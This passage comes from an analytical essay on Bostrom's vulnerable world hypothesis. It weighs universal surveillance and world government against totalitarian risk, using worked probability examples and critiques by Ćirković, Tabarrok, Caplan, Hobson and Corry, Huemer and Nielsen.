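This result depends on the even spread, which is Bostrom's prior (his assumption before seeing any evidence). If the weapon is instead hard to make, each of the 8,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year, and one success is enough to cause disaster, the risk is about 8 per cent a year. Halving the residual cuts it to 4 per cent. The chance of disaster then falls from 55 to 33 per cent over ten years, but only from over 99.9 to 98 per cent over a century. Having fewer would-be destroyers could therefore give such a world time to find an antidote, but would not make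 it safe.

### Does repression create destroyers?

Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed group of people, since policy can add to it. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Ye's father to death and the authorities force her into a labour brigade. Later, at a secret military radio base, she receives an alien message warning humans not to reply. By then she despises humanity, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

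Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance and global policing lead to creeping totalitarianism, which creates more people who want to destroy civilization.

A novel can show how this might happen but not how often. This one even contains a counterexample, because Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity out of radical environmentalism. Research on radicalization only partly supports the idea. The psychologist Randy Borum, summarizing work on terrorism, lists perceived injustice and the need for identity and belonging as common vulnerabilities among potential terrorists. But he also concludes that injustice and humiliation, though prominent in terrorists' biographies, do not really help to explain terrorism. Vast numbers of people suffer both and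 never turn to violence. Those who do are more likely to want to overthrow the regime that wronged them than to end civilization.

The importance of the vicious circle depends on the same assumptions as before. If surveillance doubled the residual to 16,000, the risk would rise by only about 8 per cent under Bostrom's even spread. If each extra person adds a separate small chance of success, the yearly risk would nearly double, and the system would have to stop half of all plotters to cancel the increase. Ćirković would invest in deradicalization, which he thinks would buy time, though he admits it would not reduce the residual to zero.

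### Would surveillance catch them?

If a monitoring system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people in a population of 8 billion, it would flag 8 million, or about 1,000 for each of 8,000 real plotters. These figures are illustrative, but any search for something so rare will produce far more false alarms than true ones unless it is extraordinarily accurate. Bostrom imagines that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. In this example, the system would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent to meet even that standard.

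A flag need not lead to prison, however, because in the High-tech Panopticon a human officer looks at the footage first. If officers quickly cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people, 80,000 of them would remain under suspicion, or ten for each plotter. Whether officers could do this depends on how different preparations for an attack look from ordinary behaviour, a condition Bostrom himself raises. Someone packing explosives around a lump of metal stands out, but a biologist growing a dangerous virus may make the same movements as one developing a vaccine.

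Missed plotters are a harder problem than false alarms. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of 8,000 people would let eight through. Eight ruined cities would fall short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but one engineered pandemic might reach it. Bostrom's objection to changing people's motives, that enough destroyers might remain, applies to surveillance too. On his even spread of probabilities, cutting the number of free plotters from 8,000 to eight would leave almost a quarter of the risk, though halving the residual would reduce the risk far less.

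Brewer adds that AI image classifiers are easy to fool and that attackers would have a strong incentive to learn how. Misplaced trust in such a system could also leave people less prepared, because governments would see less need for other defences. Monitoring in one country would not stop an attacker elsewhere from remotely triggering a catastrophe in that country.

Extending surveillance to every country could reduce the danger states face from their own citizens but make war between states more likely or more destructive. Bostrom concedes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance might help countries verify arms treaties. But without a reliable way to settle international disputes, he finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would make conflicts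 between states worse.

### Controlling materials and skills

Universal surveillance is easiest to justify when a weapon needs only common materials and ordinary skills. The case for it changes greatly when one ingredient is scarce, as in a milder variant of easy nukes. In this variant, the world learns in 1950 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by packing ordinary uranium into a box of TNT. Real uranium bombs need the rare isotope uranium-235, and enriching natural uranium, which is about 99 per cent uranium-238, takes large and complex plants.

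Governments could respond by seizing uranium mines and banning nuclear power. Private individuals would rarely obtain uranium, but almost any determined state could get a bomb because there are deposits in North America, the Soviet Union, China, India and Africa. Few countries had long-range bombers in 1950 and none had intercontinental missiles, so controls on delivery systems would be a second barrier. Even so, rebels might obtain a stray bomb during a civil war, or a state might smuggle one into an enemy port.

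Civilization could plausibly survive this without making everyone wear a freedom tag, though perhaps with occasional nuclear explosions or a few empires policing everyone else. The variant supports Bostrom's case for stronger global governance much more than his case for monitoring individuals.

Biotechnology also has bottlenecks. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than letting the public buy DNA synthesis machines. He also favours licences for amateur biohacking and stricter identity checks on customers. The background checks he recommends for laboratory staff work best soon after a discovery, while few people have the skill to use it. If only 100,000 specialists could do so, and one person in a million belonged to the residual, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the specialists did. Screening them with a false-alarm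 rate of 0.1 per cent would flag about 100 innocent people, compared with 8 million if the whole world were screened. This slightly overstates the benefit of screening, since a would-be destroyer could deliberately train as a specialist.

Bostrom calls such measures partial because they cover only some dangers and may not last. In 2019 he noted that countries did not coordinate their laboratory controls, so an attacker could look for the country with the laxest rules. The controls also focused on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technology were coming to matter more. As a technique gets easier, people outside the screened laboratories learn to use it.

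These are good reasons to expect gaps, but some of them also apply to universal surveillance, which fails too if one country refuses to take part. Its distinctive advantage is against a weapon that has no bottleneck and arrives with too little warning for anyone to create one. Bostrom is right that nobody can rule out such a weapon, but he does not estimate how likely it is compared with dangers that targeted controls could contain.

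## Totalitarian risk and control of the surveillance system

Even if universal surveillance could stop a weapon that nothing else could, the system might do more harm than the weapon. A government with such powers might kill as many people as a black ball would, and it might also become impossible to remove. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

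### The case against a global surveillance state

Maxwell Tabarrok develops this objection at length in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essay that also recommends fast and wide progress. He argues in four steps:

1. States have caused the largest deliberate death tolls in history.
2. A state charged with preventing every catastrophe would first have to stay in power.
3. It would therefore suppress dissent, along with any social change that threatened its position.
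4. A world state would have no rival to correct it.

Some of Tabarrok's figures for the first step are too high. He says Communist China and the Soviet Union probably killed more than 100 million people between them. The economist Bryan Caplan gives 65 million for China and about 20 million for the Soviet Union in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008). Caplan suspects the Soviet figure is too low, but his total clearly passes 100 million only if Nazi Germany's 25 million are added. Tabarrok also says the Khmer Rouge "executed" nearly 20 per cent of Cambodians. At least that share died, but many starved or fell ill. His claim that the Thirty Years' War killed nearly half the population of the Holy Roman Empire is at the high end of historians' estimates.

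Tabarrok accepts that none of these cases reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. The Mongol conquests, which he says may have killed more than 10 per cent, came closest. The 110 million deaths under the three totalitarian states were spread over several decades and equal about 4 per cent of the world's population in 1950.

States have still killed far more people than terrorists have, so the first step holds after the corrections. But no individual has ever had a weapon like easy nukes, so we cannot tell from history whether states or individuals would be deadlier in a vulnerable world. The Mongol conquests are also the kind of war that a world government is supposed to prevent. Tabarrok replies that civil wars can be just as deadly, and a world state could still have those.

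He guesses that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent and resist a global surveillance state. Executing them would be enough to meet Bostrom's threshold. Economic growth would also threaten the state. In feudal Europe, newly rich merchants and industrialists demanded power from the landowners. A regime that feared such newcomers would hold back inventions that might enrich them, including antidotes to dangerous technologies, while seeking new weapons for itself.

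Tabarrok adds that a government with the power to solve a problem may still not solve it. Any government could stop subsidizing fossil fuels or wasteful farming, but most continue because the subsidies benefit well-organized groups. He expects a world government to have the same weakness on a larger scale.

Tabarrok's picture is harsher than Bostrom's proposal. Tabarrok writes that any sign of dangerous research or plans would bring armed police to imprison or kill the suspect. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, an officer can first ask for an explanation, and the police arrest only the few people who ignore repeated warnings. Tabarrok also describes a state that crushes risky research, whereas Bostrom wants these controls so that research can safely continue. Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and a government that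 used its power only for this would have little reason to kill 15 per cent of its citizens.

But Bostrom does not explain what would confine a government to that task. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay suggested that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only for a limited, dangerous period. Tabarrok answered that this would work only if people had a reliable way to take the powers back.

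### Why a world tyranny might last

The totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last long. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes their fall to war, resistance and failed succession. Caplan thinks succession was the main weakness of those that were not conquered. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Their successors were less willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy.

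Reformers rose to the top partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then learns less from the rest of the world and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state could stagnate indefinitely, because there would be no better-run country for its officials to envy or its generals to fear. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving abroad.

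In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quotes his own estimate of a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. That is about half a per cent per century if the risk is spread evenly. He admits that the figure involves guesswork, and he has very few historical cases to base it on, since the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one. The figure also covers every route to such a government, so it does not measure how much a surveillance system would add to the risk. He particularly worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday will persuade countries to unite.

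Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. It would help a regime find dissidents, but he thinks the main threat to the regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose them, or medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. If he is right, global governance is the more dangerous half of Bostrom's proposal. But he was thinking of something like the telescreens in George Orwell's *1984*, which watched people in a room. Freedom tags would record officials' private conversations wherever they went, and software could search years of recordings for signs of doubt, which might solve much of the succession problem.

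Surveillance could entrench a regime in other ways. Bostrom warns that people who know they are always on record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Opponents of a government usually need to talk privately before they can organize, which the Panopticon would prevent. If the system closed off every other way of doing enormous harm, the people it was meant to stop would also have a strong reason to seek senior jobs running it.

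A tyranny might not even be good at preventing catastrophes. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, which helps explain why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such states do much better at problems their leaders take seriously, as Stalin's rapid development of nuclear weapons showed, but that would help little if the danger came from an invention nobody expected.

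In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but might later become totalitarian, when no free countries would be left outside it.

*The Time of Perils* (2025) is more favourable to Bostrom. It argues that several leading theories of international relations predict some world system of governance, unless humanity dies out first, and that such a system would significantly reduce the risk of extinction. If so, refusing to build one now may only postpone Caplan's problem. But the system the paper describes is a set of institutions and norms that settles disputes and reduces rivalry between great powers, which it could do without being able to watch everyone.

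### Who would be in charge?

Bostrom does not say who would run the Panopticon. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that this question should come before any plan to protect humanity as a whole. They draw on securitization theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by declaring that something's survival is threatened. When that something is "humanity", somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are. They fear that powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's, and that a "global security elite" would do the protecting.

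Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, such as an army at the border, and emergency measures can end when it passes. A risk is a condition that might lead to harm one day. Measures against risks have no obvious end, because such conditions are everywhere. They see Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example so far of where this thinking leads.

Ćirković replies in a footnote that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more oppressive only in proportion to the size of the threat. On this reading, something like the Panopticon would be justified only if it turned out that nothing less would save the world. This fairly describes how Bostrom weighs the measures, but somebody would still have to judge the size of the threat, and Hobson and Corry worry about that power. Bostrom's argument about timing also weakens the reply,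 because if the system has to exist before a black ball appears, governments must build it in proportion to a threat that nobody can yet measure.

One passage in Bostrom's paper gives Hobson and Corry's fear some support. He writes that, as far as the VWH is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that being able to stabilize the world need not include being able to do so by fully legitimate means. He is describing what would be enough to prevent devastation and does not recommend rule by a superpower. But worldwide consent to surveillance seems unlikely, because each person would give up a great deal of privacy for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. One of the more realistic routes to a universal system may therefore be for the strongest state to impose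 it.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, best known for defending anarchism, raised a similar problem in a blog post called "The Case for Tyranny". He considers three responses to a future in which many people could destroy the world. Targeted restrictions may fail once there are too many dangerous technologies, and defences are usually harder to build than weapons. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials. Huemer dislikes this conclusion and asks readers for a better idea. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the VWH the strongest argument for a strong state.

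One reply is that tyranny doesn't work much better than the alternatives Huemer rejects. It relies on one institution to protect all of humanity, and rulers who answer to nobody have little reason to protect anyone but themselves. Settling other planets would spread the risk, but people may be much closer to being able to destroy civilization than to leaving Earth. Huemer has shown interest in "distributed monitoring", where no central authority does all the watching, but he has not worked out how it would function. His insistence on monitoring officials is sensible, but a ruler who controls the police and courts could ignore the recordings unless somebody else had the power to act on them.

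### Can safeguards keep the key from turning?

Bostrom's main technical answer is structured transparency. The system would be designed so that each official sees only the information they legitimately need, and several independent parties must agree before the system can operate. Some of the necessary tools exist. For example, police looking for a phone that was near several crime scenes usually have to collect every number recorded at each one, but cryptographers have devised a way to compare the encrypted lists and reveal only the numbers that appear on all of them.

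Dividing control of the surveillance system could greatly reduce the risk of a tyrant seizing it. Suppose seven bodies each hold part of a digital key, and any five of them can unlock the recordings. If each body has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least five will fall is about 1 in 5,700. But if one ruling party appoints the heads of all seven, the chance may be close to 10 per cent again. A world government makes this worse, because there is no foreign power to hold part of the key. Dividing control could also delay the response to an attack, since any three bodies that refused or hesitated could keep the system switched off.

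Encryption protects the recordings only while the devices are programmed to follow the rules. A government that makes the tags could order a software update that sends a second, unprotected copy to the secret police. Bostrom says there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

Nielsen is more hopeful, though he calls Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are other ways out. He proposes searching for "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens.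 Yet Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done much less harm to individuals than he would have expected. He also thinks surveillance systems could be much improved, because most have had little outside oversight or competition and have rarely shared the work among groups with different motives.

Nielsen's comparison shows that holding a lot of data does not always lead to terror. But Apple cannot imprison people, and its customers can buy another phone. Courts, journalists and rival companies also limit what it can do. A compulsory worldwide system would remove some of these limits and could weaken the others. Nielsen says that surveillance tends towards monopoly, so competition would be hard to rely on as a safeguard. He offers a research programme and leaves the design of such a system for later work.

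The hardest problem is stopping a later government from removing the safeguards. Whoever has the authority to repair or update the system can usually also change its rules. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities activate only with a warrant and use scrupulously for many years. The cameras would still be there when panicked or malicious people came to power.

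A constitution could forbid such changes, but the ban would hold only while courts and armed forces were willing to enforce it. Physical limits might last longer. A sensor that detects only particular pathogens cannot record a conversation, even if its owner wants it to. But it also offers no protection against weapons nobody has thought of, which are the reason for having universal surveillance.

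### Building early to avoid something worse

Bostrom argues for building the system before anyone needs it because a black ball might come with little or no warning. If people denied the danger, or if nobody could explain it without teaching others how to cause it, the deadline for acting could pass before most people saw any reason to act. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to wait for clear evidence, but the argument doesn't apply to weapons that more limited controls could contain.

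Bostrom also argues that building a surveillance system early might reduce the risk of totalitarianism. If a few cities were destroyed first, frightened governments might rush to build a crude system with no protections. A careful project begun in calmer times could pre-empt it.

Suppose a surveillance system built calmly has a 2 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and one built in a panic has a 20 per cent chance. Building early is then safer only if the chance of such a panic is above 10 per cent. Even this assumes that the calmly built system's safeguards would survive the panic. A government frightened enough to build a crude system from nothing would probably also strip the safeguards from an existing one, which would take much less work. The pre-emption argument is therefore stronger for agreeing on laws and safeguards early than for installing cameras early.

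### Devastation compared with tyranny

Bostrom says that even if the project increased the risk of totalitarianism overall, the protection might be worth it. That depends heavily on how bad each outcome would be.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a black ball will devastate civilization. A global surveillance system would halve that risk but add a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, building the system is worthwhile, because it removes 5 percentage points of risk and adds 3. If devastation is only a tenth as bad as permanent tyranny, because civilization can recover from it, the 5 points removed are equivalent to only 0.5 points of tyranny risk. That is less than the 3 points added, so building the system is not worthwhile. On these figures, the system is worth building only if devastation is more than 60 per cent as bad as tyranny.

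The risk of permanent tyranny matters especially to longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. An event that met Bostrom's threshold by killing 15 per cent of humanity would be horrific, but the survivors' descendants might rebuild. A permanent tyranny could deprive every later generation of a better future. If drastic measures could themselves cause an existential catastrophe, longtermists have reason to set the threshold much higher. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. The harms would then be closer to equal, but that version requires a much more destructive black ball.

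Recovery is not certain either. In the easy-nukes story, survivors would remember or rediscover how to make the bomb, and the danger would return whenever they rebuilt enough industry. If some devastations are permanent and as bad as tyranny, while the rest are a tenth as bad, the system in the example is worthwhile if more than about 56 per cent of devastations are permanent.

The tyranny might also end. Caplan's estimate is for a government that lasts at least a thousand years, not necessarily forever. Suppose only one in ten such tyrannies were permanent and the others were a tenth as bad. The harm from building the system would then fall from 3 points to about 0.6, only slightly more than the benefit of 0.5 if every devastation were recoverable.
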